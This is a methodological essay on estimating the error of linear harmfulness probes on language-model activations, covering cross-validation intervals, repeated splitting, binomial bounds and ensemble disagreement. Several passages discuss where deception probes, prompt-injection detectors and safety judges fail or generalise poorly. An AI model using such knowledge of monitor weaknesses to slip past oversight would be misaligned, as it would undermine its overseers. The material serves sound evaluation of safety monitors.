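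The standard error can be computed from all n errors together or from the variance within each fold. When each result is either right or wrong, the first method gives exactly the normal interval from the previous section, which is nearly identical to the one Bates and colleagues found too narrow. But Bayle and colleagues report that their intervals outperformed the popular alternatives on real data. Bates and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Their own samples may be too small, or have too many features, for the large-sample theory to apply, and their target is the error of the final model.

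It's hard to say in advance which result better applies to a harmfulness probe. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to work better with more observations per feature and with stronger regularisation. A probe trained on 320 prompts has less than a tenth of an observation per feature, but researchers often regularise such probes heavily. They therefore need to check stability for each training recipe.

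### A comparison of 13 methods

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 interval methods on 19 prediction problems with tabular data. For most settings, they generated 500 datasets, computed an interval from each, and used 100,000 further observations to find the true error. The datasets had 100 to 10,000 observations, but the methods that needed the most computation ran only on the smaller ones.

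They first dropped methods whose coverage averaged more than ten percentage points below the stated 95%, or whose intervals were typically about twice as wide as a well-calibrated method would need. They also analysed three problems separately because every method did badly on them, mainly because of extreme outliers or closely related features.

Nested cross-validation and a method called conservative-Z had very accurate coverage and only slightly wide intervals with 100 and 500 observations. Conservative-Z repeatedly divides the data into two halves, estimates the error within each half, and bases the standard error on how far the two estimates differ. The halves share no observations, so the difference reflects real sampling variation. The method somewhat overstates the uncertainty because each half is smaller than the full dataset.

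Bayle and colleagues' intervals also passed the initial screening, but the version that leaves out one observation at a time did noticeably worse on small datasets. A well-known method that repeats 2-fold cross-validation five times did poorly, and for most models its coverage settled near 95% only at 5,000 observations or more. A single holdout split with 90% of the data for training had surprisingly reliable coverage because it avoids most of the dependence, but its intervals were much wider.

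Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues measured coverage of Err_XY and Err separately and found that each method's average coverage was similar for both. So in their problems, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of target. They left out AUROC because it isn't an average over single observations.

### What these methods give for 400 correct predictions

All 13 methods calculate the width of their intervals from variation in observed errors, and the example pool has no errors. The table shows the two-sided 95% intervals for accuracy that the main methods give in this case, with the arcsine and exact binomial intervals for comparison.

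| Method | Source of the width | Interval for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval, Bayle and colleagues | Spread of the 400 errors | 100% to 100% |
| Standard deviation of fold scores | Five scores of 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Nested cross-validation | Gaps between inner and outer error rates | Zero width unless a probe errs in an inner or outer fold |
| Conservative-Z | Gaps between two halves of the pool | Zero width unless a probe trained within one half errs |
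| Arcsine | Fixed width on a transformed scale | 99.76% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | Exact binomial probabilities | 99.08% to 100% |

The correction for repeated random splits doesn't help when the spread is zero, because it only multiplies that spread. The jackknife for a ranking measure doesn't help either when the ranking is perfect, because reweighting the prompts leaves it perfect.

Nested cross-validation and conservative-Z might still find errors, because their inner probes train on fewer prompts, 240 for nested cross-validation with five folds and 160 for conservative-Z if each test set has 40 prompts. Probes that make no errors after training on 320 prompts may make some after training on 160, which would show that accuracy depends on the size of the training set. But if the classes are so far apart that even the probes trained on fewer prompts make no errors, both methods will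 return an interval of zero width after thousands of extra fits.

The arcsine interval comes from an appendix to Bates and colleagues' paper. It transforms the error rate so that the standard error depends only on n:

sin⁻¹(√ē) ± 1.96 √(1/(4n))

Converting back to an error rate gives an upper limit of 0.24% for the example. This is too low, because a probe with a true error rate of 0.25% often scores 400 out of 400. The nested version multiplies the interval's width by the ratio of the nested standard error to the usual one, but when the probe makes no errors, both standard errors are zero and the ratio is undefined.

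### When a binomial interval is defensible

This leaves the binomial interval on the 400 distinct prompts. Its 0.75% bound would be exact if the prompts were independent and training produced the same probe from any 320 prompts from the pool's source, because cross-validation would then test one fixed probe on 400 prompts. Real probes vary, but the bound should be close when probes trained on different samples agree on the label of nearly every prompt from that source.

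The researcher must count each prompt once, even if the pool was re-split many times, and must have chosen the layer and other settings without looking at these folds. The claim must also be about probes trained on 320 prompts from this source. Bayle and colleagues' theorem supports the approach for large samples, because their interval treats the out-of-fold errors much as a binomial interval does. The theorem doesn't prove that Clopper-Pearson keeps its 95% guarantee when cross-validation finds no errors, so the 0.75% is an approximation that depends on stability.

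If the true variance were 2.65 times the usual estimate, as in Bates and colleagues' simulation, 400 prompts would carry about as much information as 151 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2%. That simulation had far higher error rates, so the 2% illustrates how large the effect could be and isn't an estimate for probes.

A researcher who doesn't want to assume stability can use one fold, chosen in advance, as a holdout test. The first probe scored perfectly on 80 test prompts it never saw in training, which bounds its error rate at 3.68%, however it was trained, as long as the prompts are independent draws from the source. The bound applies only to that probe, so the researcher would have to deploy it instead of the version trained on all 400 prompts. Nested cross-validation's upper limit on the standard error also relies on n/K, or 80, independent prompts.

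There is no comparable guarantee for the training algorithm. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish testing a trained model, which requires only enough held-out data, from testing the algorithm that produces it. They prove that any test that treats the algorithm as a black box has very little power unless the available data is many times larger than one training set.

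Suppose a contrived training recipe produces a perfect probe unless the training set includes one of a few rare prompts, in which case the probe mislabels everything. If 1% of training sets of 320 prompts include a rare one, the recipe's average error is 1%. But 98.8% of pools of 400 include none, and on those pools the recipe is indistinguishable from a perfect one, however the researcher splits them. A test that wrongly certifies this recipe's error as below 1% at most 5% of the time can therefore certify a truly perfect recipe at most 5.06% of the time. To certify the perfect recipe 95% of the time under the same 5% limit, the researcher would need at least 94,000 prompts, enough for 293 separate training sets.

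Regularised logistic regression isn't a black box, and one odd prompt is unlikely to make it mislabel everything. A researcher may reasonably assume this about the training algorithm, but 400 correct predictions don't establish it. Luo and Barber also show that assuming some stability isn't enough to avoid the limit. The trained models must hardly vary from one training set to another, which is also the condition under which the binomial interval works well.

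## How many times should the pool be re-split?

A researcher who distrusts a single cross-validation score can re-split the pool and retrain, which takes little compute for a linear probe. Averaging over repeated splits evens out the chance effects of how the pool was divided, but not of which prompts ended up in the pool, because every split draws on the same 400 prompts.

### Luck in the split and luck in the pool

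Suppose the researcher makes J random 80/20 splits, trains a probe on each and averages the J test accuracies. Call the average Ā. If the researcher could run every possible split of this pool, the average would settle on some value m, and a single split would land around m with variance v. Over all the pools that the source could have produced,

Var(Ā) = Var(m) + E(v)/J

The first term is the variation between pools. Another 400 prompts from the same source would have had a different m, and more re-splits don't reduce this variation because the term doesn't contain J. The second term is the variation between re-splits of one pool, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/J.

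A very stable recipe might always produce a probe that mislabels the same 0.25% of the source's prompts. A pool of 400 has a 37% chance of containing none of these prompts, a 37% chance of containing exactly one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more. With none, m is 100% and every re-split scores 100%, while with one, m is 99.75%. The researcher can find out which kind of pool they have from one round of 5-fold cross-validation, but would learn nothing from a thousand more rounds about the other pools they could have drawn.

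### Where repeated cross-validation converges

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, measured how far this limit can be from the true accuracy. They took nine public datasets with 3,196 to 48,842 examples and treated each as an entire population. They drew a pool of 200 examples from each and ran 10-fold cross-validation on it once, 10 times and 30 times, using a decision-tree learner and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier). They put a 95% interval around each average. Then they trained a model on the whole pool and measured its accuracy on the rest of the population. They repeated the experiment with pools of 1,000.

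The table counts how many of the 18 intervals in each setting contained the model's true accuracy.

| Pool size | One cross-validation | 10 repeats | 30 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 1,000 | 15 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

More repetition narrowed the intervals but did not bring the estimates correspondingly closer to the true accuracy. For the decision tree on a dataset of chess endgames, one cross-validation of a 200-example pool gave 97.0%, with an interval from 94.6% to 99.4%. Thirty repeats gave 96.7%, with an interval from 96.2% to 97.1%. The true accuracy was 93.9%, so the true error rate was nearly twice the estimate from thirty repeats.

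Training on only 180 of the 200 examples tends to lower the estimate, which explains some of the misses, since most of the intervals that missed were too low. Training size can't explain the chess interval, which was too high because that pool made the task look easier than it was.

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel conclude that repeating cross-validation is in many cases "essentially a waste of computational resources", while *Crossing the Validation Crisis* advises splitting small datasets many times. They can both be right, because more splits make the estimate steadier, but the value it settles on can still be wrong. *Reliable Accuracy Estimates from k-Fold Cross Validation* (2020) also objects that most studies recommending repetition did not consider correlation.

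### A standard error that keeps both terms

The usual standard error for J results divides their sample variance S² by J, which assumes that the splits are independent. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, add a second term:

Var(Ā) ≈ (1/J + n_test/n_train) S²

To see where the extra term comes from, let σ² be the variance of one split's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the accuracies of two splits of the same pool. The variance of the average is then

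Var(Ā) = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

The researcher can't observe σ² directly. Good or bad luck that all the splits share cancels out when they are compared with each other, so S² estimates only (1 − ρ)σ². Rewriting the variance in terms of S² gives

Var(Ā) = [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)] E(S²)

The spread between splits of one pool cannot be used to estimate ρ, so the researcher has to assume a value. Similarly, the covariance between folds cannot be estimated from a single run. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation treats a test result as depending on the size of the training set but not on which prompts are in it. Two splits are then correlated only through the test prompts they share. Two random test sets of 80 from a pool of 400 share 16 prompts on average, or one fifth, so ρ is 0.2. ρ/(1 − ρ) is then 0.25, which equals the ratio of test size to training size, 80/320.

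The table compares the two multipliers for 80/20 splits. A near-perfect probe makes too few errors for a useful illustration, so the last two columns use a stable probe that labels 90% of prompts correctly. Its accuracy on 80 test prompts has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across splits.

| Re-splits (J) | Usual multiplier, 1/J | Corrected multiplier | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
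|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.34 points | 2.01 points |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.95 points | 1.77 points |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 points | 1.64 points |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.30 points | 1.53 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 0 points | 1.50 points |

With 100 re-splits, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of five. However many times a 400-prompt pool is re-split, the corrected standard error never drops below 1.5 points, the same as for a single test of a frozen, 90%-accurate probe on 400 fresh prompts.

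The approximation can be too low or too high. Two random training sets of 320 prompts share 256 on average, which can lead their probes to make the same mistakes. If they do, ρ will exceed 0.2, and even the corrected standard error will be too small. If the probes' mistakes are unrelated, ρ will be below 0.2 and the corrected standard error will be too large.

For the running example, where S² is zero, the binomial bound on 400 distinct prompts is still the one to use.

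### A practical number

For a stable probe, the standard error after J random splits exceeds its floor by a factor of √(1 + (n_train/n_test)/J). To keep the excess below a fraction x, the researcher needs

J ≥ (n_train/n_test) / [(1 + x)² − 1]

For 80/20 splits, 20 re-splits bring the standard error within 10% of the floor, 40 within 5%, and 100 within 2%. Going beyond 20 helps little. In the 90% example, increasing the re-splits from 20 to 100 lowers the standard error from 1.64 to 1.53 points, and keeping 20 re-splits but adding about 60 prompts would achieve the same reduction.

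Repeated 5-fold cross-validation is more efficient than independent random splits because each round tests every prompt exactly once. If the probe were the same regardless of which prompts it was trained on, one round would reduce the error as far as re-splitting can. Further rounds only average out differences between training samples, so four rounds, which train 20 probes, are plenty for estimating the average score.

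Finding individual prompts that sometimes fail takes more rounds. If a fifth of retrained probes mislabel a particular prompt, the chance of seeing at least one error on it is 59% after four rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Ten rounds of 5-fold cross-validation, or 50 probes, is a sensible default for a pool of a few hundred prompts. The researcher should fix the number in advance, to avoid stopping when the score looks good. Beyond ten rounds, collecting more prompts is a better use of effort.

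### Why 20 rounds are not 8,000 tests

Twenty rounds of 5-fold cross-validation on the example pool produce 8,000 out-of-fold predictions, but these come from the same 400 prompts. If all of them are correct, the rule of three should still use 400, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the error rate. Using 8,000 would wrongly lower that bound to about 0.04%.

The stable recipe with an error rate of 0.25% scores 400 out of 400 on 37% of pools. On those pools it also scores 8,000 out of 8,000, because the later rounds repeat the same labels for the same prompts. If the 8,000 predictions were independent, a probe with this error rate would have only about two chances in a billion of getting them all right. So in 37% of experiments, a researcher who assumes independence will wrongly rule out the true error rate with near certainty.

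Real probes vary somewhat between rounds, so the repeated predictions aren't all identical. This variation measures how much the predicted label of a prompt in the pool depends on the training sample, but it gives no information about prompts outside the pool. The n in the binomial bound therefore stays at 400.

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, avoids the error when testing a system that automatically repairs a language-model agent's instructions. Across five random splits of a 500-question benchmark, the system raised accuracy on held-out questions by 1 to 10 percentage points, and two of the gains were statistically significant on their own. Nakajima also adds up the changed answers over all five splits, but treats the total as only descriptive because the splits come from the same 500 questions.

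### Error bars by pool size

Brain-imaging researchers dealt with this problem before probe researchers did. They train linear classifiers on high-dimensional measurements, often with about 100 examples. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validation scores with accuracy on separate data, in both real brain-imaging datasets and simulations. The simulations drew two classes from overlapping normal distributions, tuned so that a linear classifier would be right 75% of the time, and measured its true accuracy on 10,000 new examples.

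The resulting error bars, which cover the middle 90% of cases, were about ±15 percentage points with 30 examples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. Binomial sampling alone would give ±7 points with 100 examples and ±4 with 300. Varoquaux attributes the extra width to variation from training and to correlations between observations. A standard error computed from the spread across folds gave intervals that were at most about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

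Repeated splitting helped only a little. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016), an earlier study that Varoquaux led, had recommended repeated random splits over leave-one-out cross-validation. Leave-one-out tests on one observation, subject or session at a time, and its estimates were unstable and biased. In the later simulations, 50 random 80/20 splits gave slightly smaller error bars than leave-one-out. Varoquaux still prefers repeated splits, but says they won't fix the large error bars.

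These widths don't apply directly to a near-perfect probe, because binomial variation shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. With 300 examples, the binomial range is 71% to 79% for a classifier with 75% accuracy, but 87% to 92.7% for one with 90%. The ratio of the widths to the binomial widths is more relevant. Varoquaux's error bars were 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as binomial ones with 100 and 300 examples, similar to the factor of 1.6 that Bates and colleagues found in their simulation with 1,000 features. If a probe is right only 75% of the time on a harder pool, the widths themselves become a reasonable guide.

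### What re-splitting can find

Re-splitting is still worthwhile because it exposes problems that one split can hide. The simplest is a lucky test set. If a probe consistently mislabels four of the 400 prompts in the pool, about 41% of random 80/20 splits will put all four in the training set and give a perfect test score. A researcher who tries a few random seeds and reports the best result will probably report a perfect score.

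In a 2026 replication of Apollo Research's deception probes, a single train-test split gave an AUROC anywhere from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the seed. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to separate honest from deceptive responses, and the replication applied the same method to five smaller models. The AUROC range comes from the replication's role-playing dataset, which had 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues. The validation set contained only about 17 of the honest ones. For a set that small, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03 at an AUROC near 0.94, so sampling luck could account for most of the range.

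The replication had set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 in advance, so the choice of seed could determine whether a probe passed. It switched to 5-fold cross-validation, which solved this problem and gave an AUROC of 0.9365 for Llama-3.1-8B, just below the minimum. But when the replication tested probes on datasets they had not trained on, the mean AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Re-splitting the role-playing dialogues could not have revealed this, because the pool contained nothing from the other datasets.

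Re-splitting can also expose an unstable training method, particularly if every retrained classifier is tested on the same outside prompts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used this design for detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. They split a pool of 992 prompts three times, with a different seed each time, into 694 for training, 149 for validation and 149 for testing. They kept three test sets from other sources the same throughout. Their detectors used the text of a prompt instead of a model's activations, but the design would work equally well for probes.

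One detector was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model. On test prompts from the pool, it caught 94% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over the three splits. On an outside test whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording, it caught 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so the best and worst of the three results were more than 60 points apart. The outside test used the same prompts each time, so this difference must have come from training, either from the new sample of training prompts or from randomness in the fine-tuning, and it barely showed in the results within the pool.

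Akinrele and Gowda didn't retrain LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, so its results on the outside tests were identical for all three splits. Within the pool, the share of attacks it caught at a 5% false-positive rate had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which only the choice of test prompts could have caused. Three splits are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but they were enough to show that DeBERTa's result on the outside test depended heavily on the training run.

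The researcher can test all 50 probes from ten rounds of cross-validation on one test set from outside the pool. If their results vary widely, a single probe's result on that set is weak evidence of how well the training method works. If the results are similar, they are stable under re-splitting, though all the probes were still trained on data from the same pool.

Individual prompts are also worth checking. A prompt that the probe misclassifies in all ten rounds may have the wrong label or be unlike anything else in the pool. One that it misclassifies twice is probably close to the decision boundary, so the prediction depends on which other prompts were in the training set. Reading a few of these prompts can reveal more about the probe's weaknesses than measuring its average accuracy to another decimal place.

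These failures should also affect the bound. Suppose the first round on the example pool has no errors, but three prompts fail at least once in the next nine rounds. Reporting only the first round would give a bound of 0.75%. A cautious researcher would count all three prompts as errors, which raises the bound to 1.93%.

If all ten rounds are perfect, the bound stays at 0.75%, but the researcher has some evidence for the stability it relies on. That evidence is limited because training sets from one pool overlap heavily, so their probes will tend to agree more than probes from separate pools would.

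## What do disagreements among ensemble members show?

Ten rounds of 5-fold cross-validation produce 50 trained probes. A researcher can keep some or all of them as an ensemble, run every member on the same prompts, and record how many members label each prompt harmful. The disagreement count is the number of prompts on which the members don't all give the same label. Calculating it takes little computation, and new prompts don't need to be labeled first.

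### Old prompts and new ones

The meaning of the disagreement count depends on which prompts the members label. Suppose the researcher runs the five probes from one round on the 400 pool prompts. Four of the five trained on any given prompt, and a probe with 4,096 weights will normally label its own training prompts correctly. The fifth probe's label is the out-of-fold prediction. In the running example, all the out-of-fold predictions were correct, so the disagreement count is zero. Each out-of-fold error would have added one to the count, so it gives the same information as the cross-validation score.

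After ten rounds of cross-validation, each prompt has ten out-of-fold predictions, which can disagree. But the prompts in the pool already have labels, so the researcher can count errors directly. The number of prompts with at least one error equals the number on which the probes disagree plus the number that all ten probes get wrong.

The disagreement count is most useful on new prompts, because no member has trained on them and the researcher can collect thousands from real traffic without paying anyone to label them.

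### The least error that a split vote allows

Take two members, A and B, with error rates e_A and e_B, and let s be the share of prompts that both get wrong. With only two possible labels, the members disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Their disagreement rate is therefore

d = e_A + e_B − 2s

Since s can't be negative, the average of the two error rates is at least d/2.

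The same reasoning works for M members. If k of them label a prompt harmful, then M − k are wrong if it is harmful and k are wrong if it is harmless. Either way, the share of members that are wrong is at least

min(k, M − k) / M

Averaging this over all the prompts gives a lower bound on the members' average error rate. Suppose five members label 1,000 new prompts, and 30 prompts split them 4–1 and another 10 split them 3–2. The bound is

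(30 × 1 + 10 × 2) / (5 × 1,000) = 1.0%

This bound holds exactly for these 1,000 prompts if each has a correct label. For their source, sampling error lowers the bound to about 0.7% with one-sided 95% confidence, if the prompts are independent. Cross-validation on the example pool, taken at face value, put the error rate below 0.75%. This many split votes would therefore suggest that the new prompts are harder than the pool, or that the cross-validation bound was too optimistic.

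The 1.0% applies to the average member. A majority vote could be right or wrong on all 40 prompts where members disagree, and we can't tell which from the votes.

Disagreements also don't give an upper bound on the members' average error. Reversing every prompt's correct label would leave the votes unchanged but raise that error from 1.0% to 99.0%. The 960 unanimous prompts add nothing to the lower bound, even if all five members are wrong on many of them.

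Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) proposed co-validation, which compares two independently trained models on unlabelled data. They proved that disagreement gives a lower bound on error, and that on a single example it estimates the variance of the error. If a retrained model gets a prompt wrong with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is zero whether all retrained models get the prompt right or all get it wrong.

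Agreement is still useful if one member has already been tested on labelled prompts. The formula for d implies that two members' error rates differ by at most their disagreement rate. In the running example, the first probe's perfect score on its 80 held-out prompts bounds its error rate at 3.68%, but the researcher wants to deploy the probe trained on all 400. If the two probes agree on all of 1,000 new prompts from the same source, their disagreement rate is below 0.3% by the rule of three, so the final probe's error rate is below about 4%. This result holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds can fail 5% of the time.

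### Why probes from one pool agree so readily

Members that draw on the same small pool are trained on mostly the same prompts. Two random 80% subsets share 80% of their prompts on average, and smaller subsets overlap less.

| Training sets from a pool of 400 | Prompts per member | Prompts that two members share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random 90% subsets | 360 | 324 |
| Random 80% subsets | 320 | 256 |
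| One round of 5-fold cross-validation | 320 | 240 |
| Random halves | 200 | 100 |
| Two disjoint halves | 200 | 0 |

Ensemble members that share training prompts tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers their disagreement rate but not their error rate. Two members that each err on 5% of prompts will disagree on 10% if they share no errors, on 5% if they share half of them, and on 1% if they share nine tenths. Two members that each err on 0.5% of prompts and share no errors will also disagree on 1%.

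Disjoint training sets remove the overlap, but each probe then trains on fewer prompts, and the sets still share any pattern that runs through the whole pool. If nearly every harmful prompt in the pool begins with "how to" and few harmless ones do, any random subset will have the same pattern, and every member can learn it as a shortcut. Members normally also share a layer, a token position and a labelling policy, so re-splitting can't show whether any of these was a bad choice.

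*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted each of its probes, which predict chemical properties from a model of molecules, on 100 bootstrap resamples. It then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions and a reference direction (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The median was close to 1 for nearly every property, but the paper cautions that such stability isn't evidence that a direction is free of confounding.

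### The claim that disagreement equals test error

A more ambitious proposal is to use disagreement to estimate the error rate. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image-recognition networks and compared their disagreement rate on test images with their error rate. The two rates were nearly equal, although the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. This extended an earlier finding by Nakkiran and Bansal for networks trained on separate data.

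In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks per condition, each on 10,000 images. Networks with different training images and different starting weights had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of test images. Networks trained on the same images in different orders had an average error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2%, so disagreement somewhat underestimated error when networks shared training data.

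For two members with the same error rate, d equals e exactly when they share half of their errors. Jiang and colleagues prove that d equals e on average if the ensemble is calibrated. For harmfulness probes, this would mean that if a fraction q of all possible retrained probes label each prompt in a group harmful, a fraction q of the group really is harmful. Two random probes disagree on prompts in this group with probability 2q(1 − q). A random probe errs with probability 1 − q on the harmful prompts, which make up a fraction q of the group, and with probability q on the rest, so its error rate on the group is also 2q(1 − q).

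In the example with 1,000 new prompts, four of the ten pairs of members disagree when the split is 4–1, and six disagree when it is 3–2. The average pair therefore disagrees on 1.8% of prompts, which would be the estimated error rate under the proposed equality. But calibration also has to hold at q = 0 and q = 1, so it assumes that the possible probes never all misclassify the same prompt, an error that disagreement can't detect.

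Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular. To check whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data, researchers need labels for that data, and they could use those labels to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they suggest that researchers may be able to assume calibration when the test data resembles the training data.

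Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on CIFAR-10's own test images, and was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but the calibration theorem doesn't fully explain this pattern or show when it will fail.

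Jiang and colleagues' own experiments with changed data had mixed results. They trained each network on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Without labels, a researcher wouldn't know in which combinations the equality had failed.

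There are two further reasons for caution with probes. First, regularised logistic regression has a single best solution for a given training set, so changing the random seed or the order of the prompts gives practically the same probe. Members can disagree only because their training prompts differ, and they share most of those prompts. Second, a relationship observed at error rates of around 34% may not hold for a nearly perfect probe. The 1.8% in the example is a rough guess at best, but the 1.0% lower bound needs no calibration.

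### Equally accurate probes that would disagree

Re-splitting compares only the probes that one training procedure happens to produce. Research on predictive multiplicity measures how much models of nearly equal accuracy can differ in their individual predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) searched for such models among linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One model within one percentage point of the baseline's accuracy gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people, a measure the paper calls discrepancy. For 44% of people, at least one such model disagreed with the baseline, a measure the paper calls ambiguity.

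*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) looks for competing toxicity classifiers by fine-tuning the same architecture with different random seeds. This is closer to re-splitting than a deliberate search for models that disagree would be, and much easier, but it can find only the variation that normal training produces.

A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can almost always fit any labelling of the 400 pool prompts, and could still do so with thousands more prompts. For almost any new prompt, then, some probes that label the whole pool correctly will call it harmful and others will call it harmless, so the ambiguity over all probes that fit the pool perfectly is close to 100%.

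Regularisation selects one of these many solutions, and changing a fifth of the training prompts may hardly affect which one. Close agreement among ensemble members then reflects the biases of their shared training method as well as the evidence in the prompts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification, where many solutions do equally well on held-out data from the training source but may behave differently on other data.

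*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains models that perform similarly on familiar data but differently on other data. The more such models it can train, the less the data determines the solution. A probe researcher could compare a difference-of-class-means probe with logistic regression, or vary the layer and the regularisation. If these probes agree within the prompt pool but disagree on new prompts, the pool was too easy a test to show which of them generalises.

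### What studies of probes have measured

Most studies of probe stability compare the probes' weights instead of counting how often their labels conflict. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten probes for toxic responses on separate sets of 500 samples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25. Even so, after ordinary fine-tuning of the underlying model, the average AUROC was 0.974 for these ten probes and 0.957 for two held-out probes.

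Ensemble members with different weights can give the same labels because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. If they did, two boundaries crossing at the centre at 76 degrees would disagree on 76/180, or 42%, of prompts. When the harmful and harmless prompts form two well-separated clusters, both boundaries can pass through the gap and disagree on almost no prompts. The members may still disagree on a new kind of prompt that falls between the clusters.

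The stability of the direction also varies by layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) refitted probes for moral concepts on 200 bootstrap resamples. The average cosine similarity with the full-data direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in the earliest layers and above 0.80 in the middle and late ones. The probe for care and harm was the least stable, exceeding 0.80 in only 10 of 16 layers. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a similar check to compare probe methods. It drops a random 20% of the samples, re-splits the rest and refits the directions in 18 combinations of model and dataset. Such checks can reveal an unstable training method, but they don't provide the error bound that split votes do.

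Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, did compare the labels themselves, using fine-tuned language models instead of probes. For each of four tasks on harmful German tweets, they combined nine models in three groups of three. Models within a group differed only in their training folds, and the groups differed in the language model, the training method or the classes they learned. On the task with the most disagreement, models within a group agreed closely, and most of the disagreement was between groups. Some of the disagreement between groups was by design, because one group had never trained on the majority class and so could not predict it.

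Across the four tasks, the six models in the first two groups all agreed on about nine tweets in ten. Even so, cross-validation could give a misleading ranking of the ensembles. When classifying violent tweets, the ensemble with the best cross-validated F1 score (66.3 out of 100, averaged over the classes) scored 51.1 on the hidden test, while the winning ensemble scored 57.2 in cross-validation and 54.8 on the test.

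### Majority votes and single alarms

If a researcher deploys several probes together, the rule for combining their votes can greatly change the false-positive rate. Suppose each of five probes flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows the combined rate if their false alarms are independent and if all five raise the same false alarms, as well as the range of rates across every possible pattern of overlap.

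| Rule for flagging a prompt | Independent false alarms | Identical false alarms | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member fires | 4.9% | 1% | 1% to 5% |
| At least three of five fire | 0.001% | 1% | 0% to 1.67% |
| All five fire | practically 0% | 1% | 0% to 1% |

If an ensemble flags a prompt whenever any member does, its false-positive rate is at least as high as its worst member's, but it misses a harmful prompt only when every member does. A majority vote can remove nearly all false alarms, but only to the extent that the members raise them on different prompts. If the false alarms overlap in certain ways, the vote can be worse than its average member.

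Several recent papers justify voting by assuming that ensemble members make independent errors. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) combines detectors from different layers of a language model and derives a bound on the false-positive rate that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, assuming the layers' errors are approximately independent. If each layer has a false-positive rate of 10%, the bound for a majority vote falls below 10% only with eight or more layers.

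*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often language models that judge whether content is safe change their verdict on clear cases without good reason. If one judge does so at a rate u, a majority of three does so at a rate of at most 3u², again assuming independence. To support that assumption, the paper reports that for every pair of judges, fewer than 20% of the items on which either one changed its verdict were common to both. This would be weak evidence if errors were rare, because two independent judges that each err on 5% of items would have only 2.6% of their combined errors in common. There is even less reason to assume independence for probes from overlapping subsets of one pool.

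Under the "any member fires" rule, each member's false-positive rate can be lowered to compensate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends dividing the target rate by the number of members, which keeps the combined rate within the target however the members' errors are related. With five probes and a combined target of 1%, each probe could flag at most 0.2% of harmless prompts, a rate too low to measure with the example pool's 200 harmless prompts. Adding members may also soon stop helping. In that paper's test of detecting changes in incoming data, the best single classifier caught 46 of 49 cases, while the best pair and all three together each caught 48.

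Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, applied this rule to their 55 probes for different kinds of harm by taking the highest score. If each probe had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, together they would flag 42% of harmless prompts. Yet the ensemble's accuracy on 100 school maths problems stayed high. It missed many of the 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, particularly in the first and last layers. Average accuracy on this new data was 0.65, compared with 0.90 on the probes' own test sets. One likely reason is that the 55 probes were nearly identical. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in their weights.

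Ensemble members trained on different sources should make less similar errors. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine small text classifiers, each on a different dataset, and averaged the scores of a randomly selected subset of them for each prompt. On five datasets that none had trained on, the combination flagged 30.7% of harmless prompts and missed 34.2% of malicious ones. Using more varied members didn't make up for the difference between the training data and the new prompts.

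### Reading the split and unanimous prompts

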